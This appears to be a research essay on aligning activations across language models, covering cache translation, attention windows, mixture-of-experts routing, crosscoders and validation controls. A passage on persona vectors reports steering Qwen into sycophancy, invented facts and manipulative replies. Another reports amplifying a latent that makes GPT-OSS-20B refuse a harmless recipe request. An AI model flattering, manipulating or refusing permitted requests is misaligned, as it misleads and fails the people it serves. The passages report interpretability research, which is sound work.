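Across all six directions between Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, the target models averaged 57.6% accuracy with translated caches on questions with fixed answers, about 95% of what they scored with their own caches. On questions that ask for a passage from the text, they averaged 121% of their normal score. The training also rewards good answers to prompts, which may explain why translated caches did better than the targets' own on these questions.

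Accuracy fell much more on some tests than on average. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, Llama's accuracy was 72% with its own cache but 44% with Gemma's translated cache, even though the two caches had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Some of the loss comes from the translation method itself, because Gemma's average accuracy fell from 43% to 38% even when Lee and colleagues translated its cache back into its own format.

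### Text that one model can't reach

At a shared token boundary, both models have received the same text, but they may not both be able to use all of it. Suppose a pronoun at token 400 refers to a name at token 10. In the DeepSeek model, every layer can attend directly from the pronoun to the name. In GPT-OSS-20B, a windowed layer at token 400 covers only tokens 273 to 400, so only the full-attention layers can reach the name directly.

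This probably makes little difference to the residual stream at middle depth. By layer 12, GPT-OSS-20B has applied six full-attention layers. Once one of them has added information about the name to the vector at token 400, every later layer can use it. But if GPT-OSS-20B's first layer is windowed, its activation at token 400 can't contain anything about the name, while the DeepSeek model's can. A crosscoder trained on the first layers might then find latents that seem exclusive to the DeepSeek model only because of the window.

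Differences in attention affect caches more seriously. A windowed layer can discard keys and values once they are more than 128 tokens old, because no later token will use them. If GPT-OSS-20B is the sender, half of its layers may therefore have no cache entries to convert for most of a long text. The researcher would have to use only the full-attention layers or record the entries before the model discards them. If GPT-OSS-20B is the receiver, its windowed layers cannot use converted entries outside the window, however accurate they are.

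Linear attention and state-space models have no sharp cutoff, but their states have a fixed size, so details from far back can be lost. A transformer with full attention can look up a phone number from 5,000 tokens earlier, whereas a fixed-size state may no longer contain all the digits. These models also have no cache entry for each token to convert. One could save the state after every token, but each saved state would summarize all the text so far and wouldn't correspond to a single token's key and value.

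The cache results above don't isolate the effect of a window, but a simple comparison could measure it in the residual stream. For the first 128 tokens of a text, a windowed layer covers the same tokens as a full-attention layer. One could fit a linear map from the DeepSeek model to GPT-OSS-20B and compare its error on held-out text before and after token 128. A map from the DeepSeek model to Llama-3.1-8B would provide a control, since both models use full attention in every layer. If the error rose more after token 128 for GPT-OSS-20B than for Llama, the window would be a likely cause.

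## What changes when a model routes tokens to experts?

GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the DeepSeek model in its feed-forward layers, which use four of 32 experts per token instead of being dense. This hardly affects how one pairs the residual streams, but it complicates any comparison of what happens inside the layers.

### How a router chooses

The router is a matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. It gives each expert a score based on the layer's input $x$, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring experts (the set $T$), and adds up their outputs with weights $g_i$:

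$$s = W_r x, \qquad T = \operatorname{TopK}(s), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has three experts and $k = 2$. The scores are 2, 1.00 and 0.99, so the router picks experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the experts output (1, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), the layer's output is (0.73, 1.08). If a tiny change in the input then raises the third score to 1.01, expert 3 replaces expert 2 and the output jumps to (0.73, −1.08). In a dense layer, a tiny change in the input produces only a small change in the output.

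The damage from one such switch is limited because the expert at the cut-off has the lowest weight of those selected. That weight is at most $1/k$, or a quarter in GPT-OSS-20B.

Near ties are common in practice. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same text with the same weights in two software systems, one for generating text and one for training. Numerical details such as rounding changed about 10% of the routing decisions, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar result in Qwen1.5-MoE. The two systems chose different experts at 3.69 of its 24 layers on average, and only 8% of positions had the same experts in every layer.

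These switches measurably affect predictions. In the test by Ma and colleagues, the divergence between the two systems' predictions was 0.0015 for the expert model and 0.00064 for a dense one, Qwen3-8B. When they made the training system reuse the experts recorded during generation, the expert model's divergence fell to 0.00075. Someone collecting activations from an expert model should therefore use the same software throughout. A comparison between two models' routers also needs a baseline for how often a single model's routing choices differ between systems, which can be a tenth of the time.

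### Three places to compare

An expert layer adds its output $y$ to the residual stream just as a dense layer does, so each token still has one vector, whichever experts contributed. A researcher can pair that vector with a dense model's activation without changing the crosscoder or feature map. A linear map from a dense model can't reproduce the jumps in output when the router switches experts, so its error may be somewhat higher where experts' router scores are nearly tied.

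The activations inside an expert are harder to pair because they exist only for the tokens that the router sends there. If GPT-OSS-20B spread its tokens evenly, each expert would process 4/32, or 12.5%, of them. Out of 100 million aligned positions, a given expert would have activations to pair with a dense model's neurons at 12.5 million. If the second model instead had the same design as GPT-OSS-20B and its router chose independently, a given pair of experts, one from each model, would both be active at only about 1.6 million positions.

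Filling the gaps with zeros would treat an expert that didn't run as if it had run and its neurons were inactive. One could also run every expert on every token, but the model never uses the extra outputs. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that an expert can behave arbitrarily on inputs the router doesn't send to it.

The router's choices are available for every token, but expert numbers are arbitrary. Tran and colleagues prove that renumbering a layer's experts, along with their rows in the router, leaves the output unchanged. Expert 5 in one model therefore has no special relation to expert 5 in another.

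*Router Drift Control* (2026) describes a constructed case in which two experts give the same output on some input, so the layer's output doesn't change if the router swaps one for the other at the same weight. Two models could likewise have well-matched residual streams but completely different routing.

### Comparing two routers

One way around the arbitrary numbers is to ask which tokens share experts. For tokens $s$ and $t$ in model A, let

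$$C_A(s,t) = \frac{|T_A(s) \cap T_A(t)|}{k_A}$$

and define $C_B$ the same way. The researcher then correlates $C_A$ with $C_B$ over many pairs of aligned positions. Suppose A sends tokens 1 and 2 to expert 3, and tokens 3 and 4 to expert 7, while B sends the same two groups to experts 5 and 1. The expert numbers never agree, but both models group the tokens identically, so the correlation is 1.

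Raw expert overlap values aren't comparable across designs. If a router chose $k$ of $N$ experts at random for each token, two tokens would share a fraction $k/N$ of their chosen experts on average. With the settings listed in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), this is 12.5% for Phi-3.5-MoE (2 of 16), 6.3% for Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128) and 3.1% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (8 of 256). Overlap rises further when the router uses some experts more than others. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) cites a finding that two to five experts can take 14% to 70% of the routing weight regardless of topic.

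The alternative is to match the experts first. Tran and colleagues build a table of how much each expert in one model differs from each expert in the other, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the lowest total difference. To measure the difference, they compare either the experts' router rows or the experts' own weights. They test a matching by mixing the two models' weights in varying proportions and checking how much the loss rises. In image models with one four-expert layer, the matchings they chose ranked between 2nd and 5th on average out of 24 possible matchings.

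Matching experts between the models that Tran and colleagues trained is much easier than matching GPT-OSS-20B's experts with those of an unrelated model. Tran and colleagues replaced feed-forward layers in a pretrained network with new experts and trained only those, so their models shared all other weights and the experts received inputs in the same coordinate system. The router rows of unrelated models lie in different spaces, often of different widths, so one would instead have to match experts by how often they process the same aligned positions. A one-to-one matching also can't be complete if one model has 32 experts per layer and the other has 128.

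*PRISM* (2026) used the Hungarian algorithm to match experts across several copies of a vision model, each trained from a different random starting point. The matched experts specialised in broadly the same way in each copy, though results were more mixed in the deepest layer. This consistency is encouraging, but the algorithm picks the most similar arrangement available, so some resemblance would appear even by chance.

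No published test appears to compare the routing of two separately trained language models by either method. The nearest work compares a model with its own finetune, where an expert number refers to the same expert in both. In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) trained three mixture-of-experts models to follow users' preferences and measured how much the routing changed at each layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they chose layer 25, where routing had changed a lot and router confidence was still high. Of the 65,536 latents in a crosscoder trained on that layer, 157 belonged almost entirely to the personalized version.

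### A crosscoder between an expert model and a dense one

In March 2026, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati published the most direct comparison so far of dense and expert models, *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained one model of each kind from scratch, both with five layers and the same number of active parameters (those used on any one token). Each model made two passes through about a billion tokens, divided equally among scientific papers from arXiv, code and simple English stories. They then trained a crosscoder on the third-layer outputs of both models.

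A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly unrelated (cosine similarity around zero). Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overstated what the models had in common. They therefore reserved some latents as shared, gave each of these a single decoder vector for both models, and penalized their activity less. Earlier work on finetunes had set the penalty on reserved latents at 0.1 to 0.2 times that on the others, but this gave poor reconstructions here, and they needed a ratio of about 0.7. They also kept only the strongest activations in each batch, as Jiralerspong and Bricken do.

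The final crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. Chaudhari and colleagues sorted its latents by

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_i^{\text{dense}}\| - \|d_i^{\text{MoE}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_i^{\text{dense}}\|, \|d_i^{\text{MoE}}\|\right)} + 1\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector in each model.

| Group | Range of $\Delta$ | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert model only | 0 to 0.3 | 910 | 4% |
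| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | 82% |
| Dense model only | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 | 14% |

The latents specific to the expert model were active on more tokens than the shared ones, while those specific to the dense model were active on fewer. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that expert models develop fewer, more specialized features. But the frequencies seem to be evidence against greater specialization, since a specialized latent should be active on fewer tokens. The researchers didn't examine what the latents represent, which might have shown whether they were more specialized.

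The counts are also doubtful. We should expect independently trained models to have decoder vectors with a cosine similarity near zero, even for a concept that both represent. Forcing both models to share one decoder vector makes sense when one is a finetune of the other, but here it could split a common concept into two model-specific latents.

Some latents in the shared group had exactly opposite directions in the two models, which would be unlikely by chance if the two spaces were unrelated. These latents may correct the reserved latents. If a reserved latent adds $v$ to both reconstructions and an opposite-direction latent adds $v$ to one and $-v$ to the other, the sum is $2v$ in one model and zero in the other. The pair would then represent something model-specific, although both latents count as shared.

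The cut-offs are also loose. At $\Delta = 0.7$, the expert model's decoder vector is still 60% as long as the dense model's. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the activations. If the dense model's activations were about 1.7 times as long as the expert model's, that difference alone could bring shared latents to the cut-off for "dense only" and produce an imbalance like 3,226 to 910. Islam and colleagues used the same measure but required a value of at least 0.9, which means the weaker vector is at most a fifth as long as the stronger one.

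Even with reliable counts, the design couldn't isolate the effect of routing. The models were matched on data, depth and active parameters, which rules out some explanations, but the expert model has more parameters in total and was trained with an extra loss to spread tokens evenly among experts. The paper gives neither the number of experts nor $k$. The most important missing control is a comparison of two dense models trained from different random starts, which would show how many "specific" latents appear without routing. Repeating the main comparison with new seeds would show how much the counts vary.

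### GPT-OSS-20B without special treatment

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model without a step for routing. They used the same dictionary size, sparsity and training schedule as for the dense models, Llama and Qwen.

The method still found differences that affect behaviour. Amplifying GPT-OSS-20B's latent for copyright refusals made the model refuse even a request for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe, and amplifying another latent made it say it was ChatGPT. Both latents got the highest score for exclusivity, meaning that a linear map fitted separately from the crosscoder couldn't transfer their effects to the DeepSeek model.

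So routing doesn't prevent a useful comparison of residual streams, but it may add false differences. If an expert adds a similar vector every time it runs, the crosscoder could learn a latent that mostly indicates whether that expert was active, and the DeepSeek model would have no counterpart. Nobody has checked how many of the exclusive latents track the router's choices.

A latent's correlation with routing wouldn't be enough to show that it reflects an expert's contribution, because the router also picks experts based on the activation's content. One could instead force layer 12 to use its next-best expert on the same text. If a latent disappears whenever a particular expert is replaced, whatever the text is about, it probably reflects that expert's contribution.

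### Are experts natural units to match?

Matching experts across models would be attractive if each expert had one clear function, since a layer has only a few dozen experts, while the crosscoder has over a hundred thousand latents. Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether experts are that specialized.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (April 2026) argue in favour in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts from a few neurons at a time in 12 models. A single neuron in an expert was often enough to detect a concept that took many neurons in a dense model. They then had a language model describe hundreds of experts in a sentence each, based on the texts where each expert changed the residual stream most. One expert in OLMoE-1B-7B closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes chemical names. A second language model used the descriptions to distinguish texts where an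 expert was active from texts where it wasn't. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.8 for most experts.

The probe comparison somewhat favours expert models. Herbst and colleagues report the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives OLMoE 1,024 candidates (16 layers of 64 experts), while a dense model has only one per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens.

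In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder latents that best predict when the router picks it, and they grouped latents by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single theme would have all 20 of its latents in one cluster, and random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 clusters. Experts averaged 11.3 clusters at layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE. One expert was active both on C preprocessor directives and on herbs and spices.

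The procedure may exaggerate the variety a little because it assigns each latent to at most one expert. Related latents that predict several experts can therefore be split among them.

Much of the disagreement comes from scoring. Herbst and colleagues tested their descriptions on each expert's strongest examples, with half of the test texts positive, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used ordinary examples with 15% positive, where always answering "active" would score 0.26. On this harder test, the April method scored 0.38 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.31 for OLMoE, while RouterInterp scored 0.49 and 0.60, respectively. Both findings can be true if an expert has one prominent function and many lesser ones. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found in toy models that expert networks keep features more separate than dense ones do. That result is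 also compatible with a router that sends unrelated features to the same expert.

An expert's lesser jobs matter a great deal when we match experts across models. Suppose model A has one expert for code and spices and another for medicine and electronics, while model B groups code with medicine and spices with electronics. No expert in A then has a counterpart in B. There is no obvious reason for two training runs to produce the same groups. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* reports that very different routing designs predict text equally well, so good performance doesn't require one particular way of dividing the work among experts.

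Some of the router's choices also seem largely unrelated to which experts would work best. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared the chosen experts with sampled alternatives in four models. The router's choice was rarely among the best on tokens where the model's prediction was uncertain, so there is little reason to expect two models to agree on such tokens.

Experts are therefore poor units to match in models like GPT-OSS-20B, unless tests on two separately trained models show otherwise. They may become better units if newer designs use a smaller fraction of their experts per token. Herbst and colleagues found that experts were easier to describe in such models, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128, scored highest.

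A safer approach is to match latents first and look up the experts afterwards. Islam and colleagues do the second step within one model. For each latent, they find the experts that the router selects more often on tokens where the latent is active than on other tokens in the same texts. With a crosscoder trained on two unrelated mixture-of-experts models, the same calculation would list the experts in each model for every shared latent. If latents that share an expert in one model also tended to share one in the other, that would be evidence that the two models divide tokens among their experts in similar ways.

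## How can one check that a pairing is sound?

A matching rule returns pairs even when they are wrong. If the positions are off by one token, or one model's layer comes from a later stage of processing than the other's, a crosscoder still trains, but it may represent the mismatch with latents that look exclusive to one model.

A flexible map can also make a bad pairing look good. A linear map from a model of width 4,096 has 4,097 parameters for each output coordinate, including the constant, so it can usually fit 4,097 training pairs exactly, even if the pairing is shuffled. Only scores on new text are informative, and that text should preferably come from separate documents, because neighbouring positions in one document have similar activations. Kim and colleagues split their data by document for the Universal Activation Bus.

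### Shuffling and shifting positions

The simplest control is to break the pairing by shuffling one model's positions at random, then run the matching again. Dravid and colleagues did this with a method that matches two neurons if each is the other's best-correlated partner. Each neuron kept the same values, but they no longer lined up with the right places in the text. The number of matches fell to roughly 20 to 100 and no longer grew steadily with model size. The count can't reach zero, because the two neurons with the highest correlation overall always match each other.

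A second control used untrained networks with the positions unchanged, and it also gave few matches. Together, the controls make it unlikely that the original matches came from the spread of each neuron's values, the architecture or the number of candidates.

Random matching also shows what score to expect by chance, which can be surprisingly high. For SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues measured how many of the four models effectively use a latent. The score was 3.88 out of 4, but randomly permuting latents of similar frequency gave 3.65. Their count of latents that all four models select independently is much more informative, at 59 of 128 compared with about 3 by chance.

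A faulty pairing can also beat a full shuffle. Suppose a bug pairs each of A's tokens with the token after its match in B. Both activations still come from the same sentence, so a linear map might explain 45% of the variance, compared with 60% for correct pairs (both numbers are invented). Shuffled pairs would give about 0%, so comparing against them wouldn't reveal the bug.

Shifting one model's activations by a few positions in each direction is a sharper test. The score should peak at a shift of zero, but with this bug it would peak one position away. It needn't fall equally on both sides, because an activation can contain information about earlier tokens but not later ones.

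A shift test might also explain why five models failed the screening test for the Bus. Random guessing among 4,096 positions would score 0.024%, and the rejected models scored between 0.1% and 4.7%, so their pairs contained some signal. If shifting Gemma-3-4B by one token raised its score from 1% to nearly 100%, misplaced positions would be the cause.

### Comparison with a direct linear map

Comparison with a direct linear map between two models' activations shows how much a more elaborate method adds. Ognev and colleagues fitted such a map on 1.7 million positions. It explained 61.0% of the variance, compared with 72.6% for SharedSAE, and did worse on all twelve ordered pairs of models, by 8.5 to 17.9 percentage points.

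They also checked whether latents with the same number correspond across the two models. Maps that could predict each latent from any combination of the other model's latents explained 0.66 to 0.70 of the variance in the latents' values. Using only the latent with the same number, rescaled, explained 0.69 to 0.74. If the numbering had been wrong, the maps that could use any combination should have explained more.

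Neither comparison can establish that the pairs are sound, because the map and the dictionary are both trained on them. A badly chosen layer would probably lower both scores.

The result also depends on the score used. For the models that passed the Bus screening, the linear map nearly always found the right text but explained only 34% to 44% of the variance. Finding the right text is easy when most of the other candidates come from different documents, since the topic may be enough to identify it. On a harder set, in which many texts were similar in meaning, the finished Bus ranked the right one first in only 61% to 79% of cases. A test of token positions should therefore include neighbouring tokens from the same text among the candidates.

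### The same model on both sides

Correlations between matched latents can fall below 1 even when the activations are paired correctly. Ognev and colleagues trained two sparse autoencoders on the same Qwen3 activations from different random starts and matched each latent with its best-correlated partner. The median correlation was 0.77. Both autoencoders used the same activations, so the pairing was correct by construction and the shortfall comes from training the autoencoders.

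The median between separately trained dictionaries for different models was 0.45, and individual pairs of models ranged from 0.40 to 0.51. The fair ceiling for these numbers is 0.77 rather than 1, although it comes from a single pair of dictionaries for one model.

The gap between 0.45 and 0.77 still combines real differences between the models with any errors in the pairing. One could estimate how much a pairing error lowers the correlation by introducing it on purpose in the same-model comparison. For example, one could take the second dictionary's activations from one token later. If the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.60, that drop would be due to the shift alone.

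SharedSAE's latents had a median correlation of 0.79 between models, slightly above the ceiling, even when latents were selected separately for each model. Joint training pushes the same latent to represent the same concept in every model, while separate dictionaries can divide concepts differently. The higher correlation therefore doesn't mean that two models are more similar to each other than one model is to itself.

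Comparing decoder directions is a check that depends less on which latents the models select. Two latents with similar directions in one model should also have similar directions in the other. Among latents that all four models use, the correlation between these similarities was 0.31, compared with 0.00 for shuffled latents, which is real but weaker evidence of a shared structure.

### Failures that an average hides

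A pairing can work on most text but fail on one kind. Ognev and colleagues grouped positions by token frequency, type of content and place in the sequence. In every group, all four models agreed on between 52 and 60 of their 128 latents, and the lowest count for any combination of groups was 49.

Splitting positions into groups reveals an error only if the error affects some groups more than others. In their data, 93% of windows held a single token in every model, so a fault confined to longer windows would barely change the average. If agreement were 60 on single-token windows and 3 on the others, the average would still be 56, but grouping by window length would reveal the fault. No grouping can reveal an error that affects all positions equally, as a poor choice of layer might.

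Testing on a different source of text can show whether the agreement depends on the training corpus. The median correlation between SharedSAE's latents was 0.72 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.79 on the original source. All four models shared a median of 21 of each latent's 50 strongest positions on Wikipedia, compared with 26 in a sample of the same size from the original source. Ognev and colleagues describe the results as unchanged, though both figures fell somewhat. Both sources are English prose, so the test provides little evidence about code or other languages.

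### Transferring something new

A stricter test uses a direction that played no part in building the alignment. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with three "persona vectors" in Llama that they had found without the crosscoder. Adding these vectors to the model's activations makes it evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. No single crosscoder latent closely matched any of them. The highest cosine similarity was 0.35 for the evil vector, 0.38 for sycophancy and 0.26 for hallucination.

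To transfer a vector $v^A$ from Llama to Qwen, they took the ten shared latents whose Llama directions $d_i^A$ were most similar to it. They then averaged the same latents' Qwen directions, using the similarities as weights:

$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A)$$

With only two latents, weighted 0.3 and 0.1, the first would contribute three quarters of the average. Finally, they rescaled $v^B$ to the length of $v^A$.

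The transferred vectors changed Qwen's answers in the expected ways. Qwen flattered the user, invented Nobel Prize winners and gave manipulative replies, whereas Llama's evil replies had been more nihilistic.

This suggests that at least some shared latents correspond across the two models, but the published evidence is only sample answers, with no scores or control vectors. The evil vector is also less independent of the crosscoder than its low similarities suggest, because its two closest latents represented sadistic violence and manipulation. The result may therefore mostly show that these two latents have the same meaning in Qwen.

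The hallucination vector is a more interesting case because its closest latents represented formal and corporate writing. However, a random vector of the same length might also make a model get facts wrong. Ognev and colleagues used random latents as a control when they steered their four models with 12 shared latents. Steering at twice a latent's typical strong activation raised the rate at which its concept appeared in the text by 0.30 to 0.42, while random latents changed it by at most 0.04.

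Persona transfer probably can't detect small position errors, because a trait such as sycophancy persists from one token to the next. It also tests only the shared latents.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret because bad pairs would weaken both the crosscoder and the separate linear map that Jiralerspong and Bricken use to check exclusive latents. That map also needs paired activations, presumably matched by the same rule.

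Their formula for the map may cause a further problem. It sends a latent's direction $d$ to $Wd + b$, but the constant $b$ belongs only in a map of whole activations. Adding $d$ to an activation $x$ changes the mapped activation by

$$\left(W(x + d) + b\right) - \left(Wx + b\right) = Wd$$

Including $b$ would push every transferred latent partly in the same direction. In the published examples, a latent for floating islands and one for legal time limits both made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". The cause may be $b$, or this may be how Qwen breaks down under strong steering. Repeating the test with $Wd$ alone would show whether $b$ contributes.

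### Running the other model on translated activations

One can also replace a model's activations with translated ones and let its remaining layers make predictions. Ognev and colleagues encoded text with one model and decoded it into another's space, using one fixed scale per pair of models. They compared the next-token loss $L$ with the loss when every activation is replaced by the average activation:

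$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{translated}}}{L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

Translated activations recovered 0.92 to 0.96 of the difference, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the target's own reconstructed activations. Using the fixed scale also resolves the concern that SharedSAE's translations work only because they use the length of the target's own scores.

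This measure is lenient because the average activation is a poor substitute. If the loss is normally 2.4 nats and rises to 8.4 with the average activation, recovering 94% of the difference still leaves it at 2.76, a large increase for a language model. A stricter measure, the divergence from the target's normal predictions, was 0.45 to 0.65 for translated activations and 0.27 to 0.32 for the target's own reconstructions.

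Kim and colleagues tested the Bus in a similar way. When they passed a model's activation through the Bus and back into the same model, it made its usual prediction 92% to 98% of the time, so a realistic ceiling for this test is below 100%. For activations from another model, the rate was 72% to 88%.

The test lacks a low-end control, such as giving the receiver an activation from an unrelated text. Since the receiver keeps its own activations at every earlier position, it might often make its usual prediction even then. Kim and colleagues used this kind of control in a different test, which reconstructed activations from written descriptions. The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.85 with the right activation and about 0.33 with one from another text. Without the control, one might have assumed a baseline of 0.

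### Same meaning, different effects

Shared latents match more closely across models in the concepts they represent than in their effects. Ognev and colleagues labeled 90 latents separately for each of four models, using that model's strongest examples, before comparing the labels. For 88 of the latents, all four labels named the same concept. That rate probably doesn't hold for the whole dictionary, because they had chosen most of the candidates partly for their high correlation between models.

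Another check was to add each candidate latent's direction to the activations and list the 30 tokens it promoted most. The median overlap between two models' lists was only 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. Comparing tokens as strings understates the agreement. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma 3 but the Chinese equivalent in Qwen3.

Other scores support the same conclusion. On a sample of 100 latents, scores for how well a label described a latent's activity correlated at about 0.92 between models. Scores for whether changing the latent had the effect its label predicts correlated at only 0.37. The separate input and output scores correlated at 0.52 and 0.48. Because the input score also concerns what a latent detects, these two correlations show moderate agreement overall rather than a gap between meaning and effect.

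The gap makes sense given how the latents are trained. The models process the same text, and the loss rewards latents that reconstruct activations at the same positions. The loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with a latent, and those layers differ between models. Some latents also seem to represent something in the input without causing the model to generate text about it. In the steering tests, latents for month names and citation years did not have the expected effect in any model, while a geology latent did in all four.

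Measurement noise may account for part of the gap. If scoring the same latents twice in one model gave a correlation of 0.6, one couldn't expect a much higher correlation between two models. Repeating the scoring within one model would give an estimate of this upper limit.

Weak causal agreement is therefore not enough to reject a pairing. Latents can also agree in meaning when their layers are poorly matched, because a concept can persist in the residual stream for many layers. For example, latents at layers 12 and 20 might deserve the same label, but fewer layers can act on a change made at layer 20.

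### A procedure for a new pair of models

The first five steps need only a small sample, so they can come before the main data collection.

1. Confirm that both tokens in each pair end at the same byte of the original text. Count the unused tokens by language, type of text and window length. Jiralerspong and Bricken and Ognev and colleagues have published similar counts, though not all of these breakdowns.
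2. Fit a regularized linear map in each direction and score it on separate documents. The Bus screening is a precedent, but it did not deliberately include neighbouring tokens among the candidates.
3. Shuffle one model's positions and repeat the test, as Dravid and colleagues did for neurons.
4. Shift one model by one, two and five tokens in each direction. The score should be highest with no shift. This control appears to have no published precedent.
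5. Shift the layers. For layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B, compare layers 14 to 22 of the DeepSeek model. Wolfram and Schein and others have compared layers in this way, but to study similarity and not to validate a crosscoder's pairs.
6. Train two dictionaries on one of the models to find a realistic ceiling, then break down the cross-model results by token group. Ognev and colleagues did both, but not by window length.
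7. Transfer an independently derived vector, together with random vectors of the same length. Persona transfer is a precedent for the first part, and the SharedSAE steering tests are a precedent for the controls.
8. Run each model on translated activations, on its own reconstructed activations and on translations from unrelated text. The SharedSAE and Bus experiments cover the first two, but the third appears to be new.
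9. Retrain the crosscoder on pairs shifted by one token, and again with a neighbouring layer. This also appears to have no precedent across architectures. The token shift shows what a known pairing error does to the results. If a difference between the models disappears with the neighbouring layer, check whether it also disappears with a new random seed before blaming the choice of layer.
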